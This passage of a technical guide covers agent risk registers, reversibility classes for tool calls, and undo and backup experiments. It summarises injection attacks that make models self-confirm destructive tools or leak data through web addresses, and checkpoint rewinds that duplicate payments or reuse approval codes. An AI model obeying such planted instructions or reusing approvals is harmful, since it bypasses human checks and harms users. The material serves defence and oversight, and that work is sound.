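The incident rates apply to whole organisations, but each row of a register usually concerns one agent and one kind of accident. Suppose half of all organisations have an incident in a year, and each organisation's agents are equally risky and fail independently. The yearly chance of an incident for any one agent is then about 1.4% if each organisation runs 50 agents, and about 13% if each runs five. To choose between these figures, the shop would need to know how many agents the respondents had and what those agents did.

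The 10% in row 14 can stay for now because nothing in the surveys contradicts it, but the shop should label it a guess. The true figure could be lower, since deleting live orders is only one of many possible incidents, or higher, since this agent deletes records every night and most agents don't. The shop can replace the guess once it has logged how often the agent tries to delete a live order, including attempts the database blocks.

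None of these surveys can show that keeping a register reduces losses. Each collected answers at a single point in time, and organisations with better controls differ from others in many ways. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, for example, reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. Of their organisations, 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, and the share was 81% among those with the most mature governance. Those organisations may run more agents, notice problems sooner or switch agents off more quickly, so the higher share doesn't show that good governance makes agents fail. A fair test would follow similar organisations before and after some of them adopted a register, and would take losses from their accounts rather than from managers' memories.

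## Classifying agent actions by whether they can be undone

The shop doesn't need a reliable accident rate to fill in the column "Can anyone undo it?". The answer depends on which copies exist, who can restore them and who has seen the result, and the shop can check all of that before launch. Its register has so far used three labels: restorable, compensable and irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, add two more, along with rules for assigning all five to tool calls. Their preprint, dated 17 November, calls the labels Reversibility Classes:

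| Class | Recovery criterion | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is saved, the principal can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | Recording a new version of a project in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
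| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort. The class also covers changes to access, passwords and availability | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab that may hold an unsaved draft |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the consequence or make up for it | Never act alone | Changing database rows without saving the old values |

Creating a table is R2 rather than R1 because deleting the table can leave a small internal record behind. "Never act alone" still allows an action if a person authorises it.

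R3 is the most useful addition. The deletion at PocketOS is hard to classify with only three labels, because a copy of the data existed but Crane couldn't reach it without the hosting company. A recovery that depends on an outside company is R3, even if it succeeds.

### Three conditions for an exact restore

The shop labels a change "restorable" only if an earlier state was saved and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. For R1, the saved state can be a complete version history or a complete copy made before the call. R1 also requires that the principal, the person or account whose powers the team is assessing, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.

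A good backup preserves only the saved state. Suppose the clean-up agent logs the full details of every order it deletes. If the employee on duty doesn't have permission to add orders to the database, no one can use the log to restore them until an administrator arrives. And if a customer has read the cancellation notice and bought the same item elsewhere, restoring the order won't bring back the sale.

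Waghmare and Sufi assume that each call does exactly what the agent requested, so their classes don't cover faults such as a mail service sending the same message twice. A team still needs a method like FMEA to find those faults.

### How a call gets its class

The classifier is software that follows fixed rules and doesn't use a language model. A tool's record gives its base class, which reflects the broadest effect the tool can have. If a tool can both read and delete, deletion determines the class. The record may also contain rules that lower the class for particular arguments, the details an agent supplies with a call. The classifier checks these rules in order and applies the first match. If an argument is missing or no rule matches, the base class stands. A tool without a record counts as R4, unless it comes from a trusted source and has usable labels of its own.

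A database tool that accepts any command has a base class of R4 because it could delete every order. When the agent only needs to list the test orders, a rule can lower the call to R0, but the rule has to describe a harmless query narrowly, such as one that reads named columns from one named table. Checking that the command starts with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading data, isn't enough, because a SELECT command can also run a stored function that deletes rows.

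A payment's class depends on which way the money goes. If an agent charges a customer by mistake, the shop can refund the money, so the charge can be R2. If the agent issues a refund by mistake, the shop needs the customer's cooperation to get the money back, so the refund is R3. Even the charge is R2 only if its consequences have a limit, and Waghmare and Sufi warn that having a refund function doesn't prove they do.

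A message to a customer is R4 even if the mail service lets the sender delete it later, because the customer may already have read it. An organisation can't use a local exception to lower that class if the message discloses something to an outsider. Saving a draft discloses nothing, so the shop could class it as R1.

For other actions, an organisation may lower the class by saving the earlier state first. It has to specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the software can't confirm the copy before the call, the higher class applies. For R1, a fresh copy made just before the clean-up would be enough, but the shop's planned hourly copy would not, because it could lack up to an hour's orders. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it is complete, so the shop has to do both.

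#### Notices that go out as a side effect

The rules are less convincing when an action has side effects. If a change triggers an automatic notice, Waghmare and Sufi class the call by whether the change itself is recoverable. Deleting all 2,000 open orders could then count as R1 if there is a fresh copy, even though the cancellation notices would already have gone out. A reviewer who applied the condition about outsiders strictly would choose a higher class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

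The shop should count the notices, which makes row 14 R2 once the separate copy exists. Until then it is at least R3, because staff would have to rebuild the orders by hand and nobody can predict how many they would fail to recover.

### An inventory of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. AI helped draft and audit the labels. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, also with AI assistance, and rated all but two payment tools, for which there was too little evidence about how they work.

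| Draft class | Tools | Share of all tools | Reviewed | Same class after review | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 18 (2 unrated) | 5 | 11 | 0 |
| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 536 | 100% | 150 (2 unrated) | 75 | 67 | 6 |

The 21.5% is a share of tools, not of tool calls. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible. Both figures can be right, because agents may call a few harmless tools thousands of times and because the definitions differ.

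The review matched 75 of 148 draft labels, or 51%, but that isn't an accuracy rate. Sufi is one of the two authors and approved AI suggestions in batches for 139 of the ratings. At least one suggestion was wrong, rating a browser search tool as R0 even though it has an option to write a file. The sample also included every R1 and R2 tool, where most of the disagreement was, but only about a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighting each class by its share of the inventory would raise the match to about 74%.

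The R1 labels are risky to copy into a register. Of the 31 tools that the draft labeled R1 (restorable), the review left only one with that label. R1 is also the only class in which the suggested policy lets an agent change something without asking first or having a budget. Neither the draft nor the review is authoritative, but they disagree so much that the shop should check each R1 label with its own restore test.

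Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of the classifier's rules, and all gave the expected class. Because the expected answers came from the same rules, the checks show that the software follows its rules but don't test whether those rules are right.

### Labels that tools already have

Many teams will first look at the labels that developers attach to their own tools, which are called annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A blog post from the MCP project (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether an agent can safely repeat a call, and whether the tool deals with outside systems. If a developer leaves these hints out, the standard defaults to the worst case, a destructive tool that deals with outside systems.

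The hints don't enforce anything. A developer can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files, so under the standard, applications should not trust hints from unknown sources. Most tools may have no hints. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 1,856 MCP tools and found annotations on 325.

Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their classes. Read-only tools became R0, and any other tools that deal with outside systems became R4. The remaining tools, which stay within a closed system, became R3 if destructive and R1 if not. They could compare the resulting class with their own draft label for 481 tools, and the two differed for 118 (25%). The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these tools and a lower one for 33. Some mismatch was unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2.

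For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask for approval. Of these, 41 would need approval only under the hints, and 20 only under the draft labels. Ten of those 20 have hints marking them as read-only, although Waghmare and Sufi class them as R4. These differences are not an error rate for annotations, because nobody has independently verified the draft labels either, and the cautious defaults raise a tool's class whenever a developer leaves a hint out.

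#### Whether applications use the labels

Even an accurate label helps only if the application that runs the agent acts on it. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, traced what happens to an ordinary tool call in 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing. Some requested approval before every call regardless of the label, but 32 of the 41 had no approval step by default. The servers rarely made up for this, since an estimated 90% of destructive tools had no confirmation step of their own.

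Some of the remaining tools ask for confirmation in a way that can fail. Yao and colleagues describe a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks the user to confirm through the application. If the application can't display the question, the tool deletes the database anyway. Other tools accept a confirmation setting that the model can fill in itself. When the researchers planted malicious instructions in a list of notes, models often filled in that setting even when the instructions didn't mention it.

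Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications and found that 61% of the pairs had no approval step in force. They calculated that this would fall to 5% if applications asked before using any tool not labelled as safe. But users would also face a prompt in 83% of the pairs with a harmless tool that had looked suspicious, up from 33%.

The researchers' labels show how hard it is to judge reversibility. They used language models to decide which tools were destructive and asked two people to check a sample. The people were sure about 56 tools and disagreed with the models on five of them. In all five cases, the models had labeled an action as destructive when the people considered it reversible or harmless.

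### Replaying recorded attacks

Labels on individual tools also miss dangers that arise from combining tools, as when the calendar agent revealed a private appointment by email. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier therefore includes a session guard. Once an agent has read data, the guard assigns R4 to any call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The researchers tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tests, all using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 949 contained malicious instructions planted in the data, and 1,209 were harmless. The researchers worked out where each rule would have paused the recorded run to ask a person, without running the agents again.

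The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of them Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible:

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause for high-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Pause for every change but no reading | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

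The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, with only nine more pauses. This gain disappears if a web visit counts as ordinary reading, but an agent can leak data by putting it in the address of a page it requests, which is a good reason to treat web visits differently. All 11 cases came from tests in a simulated workplace chat, so the result supports checking web access after an agent has read private data, but doesn't show that the guard stops every attack.

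A pause doesn't stop an attack if the person then approves the action, and pauses also interrupt harmless runs. With either the guard or the read/write rule, harmless runs would have averaged about 1.6 pauses each. Under the guard, only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a pause. Saving private files first, so that some changes to them became R1, removed just one of the 1,904 pauses.

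### Searching for an undo at run time

A fixed class can't account for all the circumstances of a call. For example, an airline might accept changes to a booking only until check-in. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to look for a way to undo each change before the agent makes it. If the software finds none that is good enough, it blocks the call.

Someone first has to write down how the tools in a given field relate to each other, using five types of relation. One tool may exactly reverse another or compensate for it at a loss. A tool's effect may also be reversible only under a stated condition. The other two types cover actions that use up something irreplaceable and actions that affect the outside world. The software combines these relations with the current records to propose a sequence of undo steps.

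Each step has a score from 0 to 1. For an exact reversal, the score is the human author's confidence in the relation. For compensation, it is that confidence multiplied by one minus the loss. A step scores 0 if it is irreversible or if its condition doesn't hold. The whole sequence has the score of its weakest step:

score of the sequence = lowest score of any step in it

The software blocks anything that scores below 0.80. Suppose the author is 95% confident that a customer can change a flight back at a loss of 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the agent may proceed. With a loss of 20%, the score is 0.76, so the software blocks the change. If the plan also includes an email to an outsider, the score is 0 whatever the other steps are.

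Kang and colleagues tested this with six models in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Reward, which reflects how well an agent completed its task, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and field. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks, but gpt-oss-120B's reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. In the shop tasks, the software often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately want.

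It is also unclear whether the search helped. In a separate test with one model, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline has no exact reversals, so the software blocked almost every change. The gain was still 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so simply refusing changes might have worked as well. Nobody carried out the proposed undo steps, and reward doesn't measure how much harm the software prevented.

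For a risk register, fixed classes are more practical because staff can read and challenge them before launch. They also keep a person involved when an action is compensable, whereas POLAR lets the agent proceed if the loss is small enough. A run-time search is a useful addition when the same action is only sometimes reversible. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two approaches could work together, but nobody has tested the combination. Both depend on people describing the tools correctly. If whoever writes POLAR's relations forgets that an action sends an email, the software may approve it.

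### Competing definitions

Researchers classify the same actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable, because the sender can send a correction, and call a settled payment irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi classify an email to an outsider as R4 and a payment that the organisation can refund at a known cost as R2.

Whether an email should count as reversible depends on its content. A correction can fix a wrong meeting time but not a leaked customer list. Waghmare and Sufi's rule is safer for a mail tool as a whole, since the tool can send either kind of email. A register should state the reason next to the label, so readers can tell whether "irreversible" means that confidential information has been disclosed or only that a message has been sent.

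*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) suggests classifying actions as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible, but doesn't define the terms. "Pausable" probably refers to actions that someone can hold or cancel before they take full effect, since the paper mentions cancellation windows for transactions. That is useful to know, but it doesn't work well as a separate class, because an email that waits in the outbox for ten minutes is pausable at first and irreversible afterwards. The shop could record the ten minutes separately, next to the R4, and check whether anyone would be awake to cancel the email in that time.

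Shi and DiFranzo also recommend describing an undo by its consequences, because restoring a file doesn't withdraw a version that the public has already downloaded. They found that only two of 63 public papers and documents about agents clearly explained how to recover from an agent's action, and 38 did so partially. One person did most of the classification, and the systems may have recovery features that their documents don't mention.

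### Why severity needs its own column

An action that is easy to compensate for can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. Suppose an agent at the shop charges a customer $3,000 instead of $30. The shop can refund the money at a known cost, so the charge is R2. But if the refund takes four days, the customer may miss a rent payment. Waghmare and Sufi accept this point and don't offer their classes as a replacement for a severity rating.

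The opposite also happens. When the mail assistant replies "Thanks, see you on Tuesday", the message is R4 and almost certainly harmless. If the owner had to approve every such reply, the assistant would save little time. The shop should therefore set its limits from both ratings:

| Action | Class | Severity | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete test orders after making a fresh copy | R1 | Low | Act, then report the number deleted |
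| Charge a customer | R2 | High if the amount is wrong | Cap each charge at the order's total |
| Send a routine reply to a known contact | R4 | Low | Authorise in advance, for up to 20 recipients an hour |
| Send a file to an outsider | R4 | High if it contains customer data | Require the owner's approval |

The routine reply and the file go through the same mail tool and have the same reversibility class, so the class alone can't distinguish them. A rule about attachments would catch the file, although the assistant could still paste customers' addresses into the text of a reply.

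## Experiments on restoring what an agent changed

A class such as R1 is a prediction that someone could restore the earlier state, and a team can test it by making the change and then trying to undo it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with files, Git projects, databases and browser tabs. Most methods worked when nothing else had changed since the agent acted. Several failed when a colleague had since added something, because restoring the earlier state also removed the colleague's work.

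There are four common ways to undo a change:

| Method | How it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | Replace the current version with a complete copy saved earlier | Everything added since the copy disappears |
| Run an inverse command | Use a command with the opposite effect, such as deleting a table that the agent created | The command leaves something behind or removes too much |
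| Compensate step by step | Make up for each completed step with a further action, starting with the latest | Some steps have no such action, or the action costs money or fails |
| Merge | Remove only the agent's change and keep what others did later | Software can't safely separate changes to the same line |

### Files that a colleague has edited since

Suppose a shop keeps its customer policies in a text file with two paragraphs. An agent that should only correct spelling changes the returns period by mistake, and an hour later a colleague updates the delivery time. This example is invented, but Waghmare and Sufi tested the same sequence of edits.

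| Stage | Returns paragraph | Delivery paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's edit | Customers have 14 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within two days. |
| After the agent's edit | Customers have 40 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within two days. |
| After the colleague's edit | Customers have 40 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within three days. |
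| Recovery by restoring the whole file | Customers have 14 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within two days. |
| Recovery only if the file is unchanged | Customers have 40 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within three days. |
| Recovery by three-way merge | Customers have 14 days to return an item. | Orders leave our warehouse within three days. |

Restoring the whole file corrects the returns period but also brings back the old delivery time, which the shop can't meet. The more cautious method checks whether anyone has changed the file since the agent's edit. Because the colleague has, it leaves the file for a person to fix. This keeps the colleague's change, but customers will read "40 days" until someone corrects it.

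A three-way merge compares the version just after the agent's edit with both the saved copy and the current file. The saved copy differs from that version only in the returns paragraph, and the current file only in the delivery paragraph, so the software can apply both differences. If the colleague had instead changed "40 days" to "40 days for unopened items", both differences would affect the same line, and the software would leave the decision to a person.

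Waghmare and Sufi tried the three methods on four small files, which differed in their characters and line endings. They put each file through four situations, for 48 observations in total:

| Situation | Whole-file restore | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
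| Later edit to the same line | Later edit lost | Left for a person | Left for a person |
| No saved copy | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked | Agent's edit blocked |

Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases that had any. The results were identical across the four files every time, so the 48 observations amount to roughly a dozen different tests.

The merge did best, but it compares only text. If the colleague had read "40 days" and added a sentence about storing returned items for 50 days, the merge would keep that sentence even though the reason for it was gone. Someone should therefore read the merged file. Waghmare and Sufi made all their edits one after another, so they didn't test what happens if a colleague saves the file during the restore.

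### Undo commands in Git and SQLite

A team might assume that any change in Git is reversible because Git keeps earlier versions. Waghmare and Sufi tested six tools for Git and for SQLite, a small database program, in 16 situations, using two sets of invented data for each. Repeating all the tests gave the same results.

A commit is a saved version in Git. The tool's documentation recommends undoing one with a soft reset, which makes the previous commit the latest one again without touching the files. This worked after an ordinary commit but failed when the agent committed while someone was partway through merging two lines of work. The files came back, but the markers that record an unfinished merge did not. If a developer didn't notice and committed the files, Git would store them without a link to the other line of work, which can cause confusing conflicts later.

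The undo also failed when a colleague had made a commit after the agent's. Going back one version removed the colleague's commit from the project's latest version and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was recoverable. A simple check prevented this error by stopping the undo if the agent's commit was no longer the latest.

Git can also lose a version that nobody has committed. Developers stage a file to choose what goes into the next commit, and they may keep editing it afterwards. When an agent unstaged such a file, staging it again picked up the newer edits instead of the version the developer had chosen.

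In one SQLite test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted both the table and the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compares only those two states would pass. A restore test should therefore include data that people add after the mistake.

SQLite has a rollback command, but it could not undo an agent's changes to existing rows because the tool makes each change permanent before it returns a result. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old values first and wrote a conditional undo. For example, if an agent changes a product's price from $20 to $25, the undo sets it back to $20 only if it is still $25. This restored the row in all four tests where nobody had changed it since, including two where someone had changed a different row. When someone had changed the same row, the undo left the newer value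 in place.

This is probably the most useful test for the shop, because the shop's orders are rows in a database. Saving the old values made an R4 action recoverable, and the condition protected other people's changes. But if a colleague has reviewed the $25 price and decided to keep it, the row looks unchanged, so the undo will overwrite that decision.

### Reopening a closed browser tab

Agents that use websites may close a tab containing a half-written form. Browsers have a command to reopen a closed tab, and Waghmare and Sufi tested whether the text came back too:

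| What the tab contained | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text box, nothing saved | Full text | Full text | Empty |
| Plain text box, page saves every edit in the browser | Full text | Full text | Full text |
| Plain text box, page saved only the first edit | Full text | Full text | First edit only |
| Editor with formatting, nothing saved | Empty | Empty | Empty |

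The way the page was reopened also affected what was recovered. Retyping the page's address instead of reopening the tab restored only what the page itself had saved. Restarting Chromium or Firefox also lost the contents of the unsaved text box. Starting either browser with a fresh user profile lost even the text that the page had saved after every edit.

The difference between Safari and the others may be partly due to the test method, because the researchers operated Safari through its normal menus and the other two through automation software. They also didn't test drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many mail services do. But a register entry such as "the user can reopen the tab" is too vague unless it includes the browser, the type of editor and the place where the draft is saved.

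In all these tests, Waghmare and Sufi used small invented examples on local machines and chose situations that might expose a weakness. The results can therefore disprove a claim that an undo always works, but they can't show how often one would fail in a company's live systems.

### Compensating for a job with several steps

An agent's job may involve several companies, and no single snapshot covers all their systems. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987, divides a long job into steps and pairs each step with an action that compensates for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts the pattern to agents. In its example, an agent books a flight to Berlin, a hotel there and a train to Cologne. If the train booking fails, the system cancels the hotel and then the flight.

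In general, each step T has a compensating action C. If step T4 fails, the system runs C3, C2 and C1 in that order. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

The result is usually compensation rather than an exact restoration, since the airline may charge a cancellation fee and the hotel may have turned away another guest. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, points out that the pattern assumes a compensating action exists and the system can reconstruct the earlier state. Neither is true once an agent has disclosed a secret. Compensation can also fail, for example if the hotel's website is down, so a register should name someone to finish it by hand.

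Chang and Geng tested their system against four language models in March 2025, using four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding. None of the tests booked or cancelled anything, so they don't show whether compensation works in practice. They are better evidence of whether a model keeps track of what has already happened.

In one problem, friends are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 triples the driving time to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport just after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Claude 3.7 mentioned the accident but didn't allow more time for the affected journey.

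Chang and Geng claim that only their system handled the accident correctly, but they also describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible and report no success rates. The models are also old by now. As a remedy, they propose recording every completed step outside the model, in a log that it can't rewrite. This is still sensible, because someone who has to compensate for an unfinished job needs that list anyway.

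### Restoring an agent can repeat its actions

Many agent tools let a user rewind to a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the agent's conversation and progress. Some checkpoints also include files. The system in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores changed files in the agent's workspace and removes new ones, but it can't retract an email the agent has sent.

Rewinding an agent can cause further damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and completes the transfer. A service that Bob controls then crashes the agent, and the software automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no record of the payment, so it pays again with a new reference number. The bank relies on reference numbers to spot duplicates, so it accepts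 the second payment and Bob receives $1,000.

An ordinary program avoids repeating an action after a restore by sending the same request again, including the reference number, so that the service can recognize the duplicate. A language model writes the request again, and the new version may differ. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank and other simulated services. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint repeated the action, and none of the ten runs without a restore did.

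The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the action they wanted to repeat, so the 100% doesn't measure how often actions repeat in everyday use. But they found reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including resent emails in one and repeated charges in another. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen only once.

Rewinding an agent can also make a used approval usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data with a single-use code, and the agent deletes it. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete another customer's data with the same code. In tests, this succeeded in both attempts when the server checked only that the code was genuine, but failed whenever the server kept a list of used codes. An approval gate therefore needs a record of used approvals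 that rewinding the agent can't change.

Zheng and colleagues propose software that logs every irreversible call outside the agent. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the two calls mean the same thing, the software returns the old result without repeating the action. If they differ in substance, for example because the recipient is new, it blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a separate branch of work. The researchers haven't tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that the comparison model could make mistakes.

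#### Fixed reference numbers

A simpler precaution is to have ordinary software create the reference number from job details, such as the order number, so that it stays the same on every attempt. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a similar situation, where a service carries out an action but its confirmation gets lost. In each of 2,880 pairs of runs, the same task was run once normally and once with the confirmation lost.

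Agents completed 84% of the normal runs. On the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from a lost confirmation 47% of the time. When agents simply tried again, they duplicated an action in 53% of trials.

Fixed reference numbers reduced duplicates only to 45% overall, and all the remaining duplicates came from six tasks where the receiving service ignored the numbers. In the three tasks where the service checked them, agents always recovered and never duplicated anything. Without the numbers, agents had recovered in 40% of trials for a subscription renewal and 65% for a bank transfer.

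The main tests used two small language models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Sah and colleagues report a similar gap between normal work and recovery with newer commercial models. Before the shop lets an agent issue refunds, it should send two refund requests with the same reference number in the payment company's test system and check that only one refund goes through.

A log on the agent's side helped much less, raising the recovery rate by only about one percentage point over trying again without one, because it showed what the agent had requested but not whether the service had done it. The researchers had deliberately given this method no way to check with the service. In practice, an agent often can check, and it should before trying again.

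### Agents that undo their own failed repairs

Researchers have designed many ways to undo an agent's changes but have rarely measured how well they work. *Always-On Agents* found rollback in 27 of the 435 entries it surveyed, but no measurements of recovery. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did measure whether an undo helps agents finish repairing faults in cloud systems, where a bad repair can make things worse.

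Before each attempt, the system records the current state and a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service commitments + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The positive weights w₁ to w₃ set how much each problem counts. An agent may then run up to 20 commands. If the severity is no higher afterwards, the system keeps the changes. Otherwise it undoes them in reverse order. For example, if a bad software update raises the severity from 15 to 30, the system reverses the update and the severity returns to 15.

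This only works if every command is reversible, so the system blocks commands it can't undo or replaces them with safer ones. When an agent asks to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. Only one agent at a time may change anything.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions with the model GPT-4o on 13 simulated faults:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
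| Undo a failed attempt, then try again | 9 of 13 (69%) | 812 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 of 13 (23%) | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15%) | 73 seconds |

Retrying added one repair, and undoing the failed attempt before retrying added six more. The best competing agent with the same model repaired six of the 13 faults. The sample is small, but the gap between retrying with and without undoing is large enough to suggest that a failed repair often makes the next one harder.

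A second test, with 18 faults, is less convincing. The system repaired nine (50%), compared with a 9% success rate for the competing agent. But for eight of the faults it relied on a quirk of the simulation, in which restarting the affected component made the fault disappear. Chen and colleagues admit that restarting may not work for lasting faults such as a wrong setting.

They also assume that an undo restores the earlier state exactly and that no other agent makes changes in the meantime, so they don't cover the case where an undo erases a colleague's later work. The severity score counts alerts and failing machines but not missing data. If an agent deleted 60 of the shop's orders without triggering an alert, the score wouldn't rise and the system would keep the change.

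None of these tests took place in a company's live system. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, finds that the evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. Excluding agents that run cloud systems, it counts only one study of agent applications in live use.

### What to write next to "reversible"

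Suppose the shop's clean-up agent deletes 60 live orders at 2 a.m. and staff notice at 9 a.m. They have a complete copy of the database from just before the clean-up. The shop receives 400 orders a day, so about 117 new orders have arrived in those seven hours. Replacing the whole database with the copy restores the 60 deleted orders but erases the 117 new ones.

Re-entering the 117 orders at $20 each would cost about $2,300. Re-entering the original 60 would have cost $1,200, so the restore would do more damage than the agent. The restore would also mark as unshipped any order the warehouse had shipped since 2 a.m., and staff might send it again.

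PocketOS may have had a similar problem, because any bookings the rental companies entered in the old copy over the weekend would have been missing from the data Railway recovered.

"Reversible, because we have a backup" is therefore not enough for a register. The entry should name the saved state, the people who can restore it and the protection for later work:

| Detail | Entry for the clean-up agent |
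|---|---|
| Saved state | A complete copy of the orders, made immediately before each clean-up, and a list of the order numbers that the agent deleted |
| Who can restore it | The head of engineering or the employee on duty, using a login that can add orders and that the agent can't reach |
| Protection for later work | Staff add back only the deleted orders that are still missing and never replace the whole database. A person decides what to do about any order that someone has already re-entered |

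Staff should also turn off automatic emails before they start, because adding 60 orders back could send 60 customers a second confirmation. If the shop can't fill in one of these rows, it should choose a stricter class.

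## Backups and recovery plans that must exist before launch

The shop's register now lists a saved copy of the orders, the people who can restore it and a way to protect later work. But a register entry doesn't prove that the copy exists or that anyone can open it, so the shop should make its recovery arrangements launch conditions that must be met before the agent gets write access (the right to change or delete data).

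Most official advice on backups is about dangers other than AI agents. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) covers disruptions such as storms, power cuts and equipment failures. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* lists the requirements of the Essential Eight, a set of basic defences against cyber attacks that dates from 2017. In 2024 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* for attacks in which criminals lock an organisation's data and may try to destroy its backups.

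Guidance on agents from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners lists a regularly tested incident response plan among the prerequisites for using one. But its rollback advice is about the agent's behaviour, so the details about backups have to come from the older texts. Most of those details still apply, because a mistaken agent can delete the same data with the same login as an attacker. The main difference is that an agent's damage can be harder to notice. Ransomware victims receive a demand for money, whereas an agent may delete 60 orders among thousands and report that it has finished.

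### Five conditions for write access

| Condition | Requirement for the clean-up agent | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| A copy within the RPO | The newest complete copy is less than an hour old | Backups stopped weeks ago and nobody noticed |
| Separate storage | No login or password that the agent can use opens the backup account | One login deletes the orders and the backups |
| Copies that nobody can change | Each copy stays unaltered for 90 days | A slow mistake outlasts the good copies |
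| Delayed deletion | Deleted orders stay recoverable for seven days | A deletion becomes final before staff return |
| A timed restore test | Staff have restored the orders within four hours | A copy exists but nobody can use it in time |

#### A copy within the RPO

More frequent backups mean less lost data (James L, 2019, *Offline backups in an online world*). But the possible loss covers more than the interval between copies, because each copy takes time to finish. Suppose a copy starts every 60 minutes and takes ten minutes. If the agent deletes everything just before a copy finishes, staff have to use the previous one, whose data is almost 70 minutes old. The shop would lose about 19 orders instead of 17. To meet its RPO of one hour, it has to start a copy every 50 minutes.

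A backup schedule also doesn't prove that the backups work. When PocketOS needed a backup, the only copy it could find was three months old. The NCSC recommends an alert when backups stop. The shop could add a nightly script that checks the age of the newest copy and starts the agent only if that copy is recent enough.

The Essential Eight also requires organisations to synchronise their backups, so that they can restore everything to the same point in time. If the shop restored its orders from 2 a.m. and its stock records from midnight, the stock records would still show items sold in those two hours as available.

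#### Storage that the agent can't reach

The NCSC suggests that a backup service should reject destructive requests from every customer account, including software accounts. Anyone who needs an exceptional deletion would have to authorise it through a separate channel. This rule suits AI agents well because they log in through software accounts.

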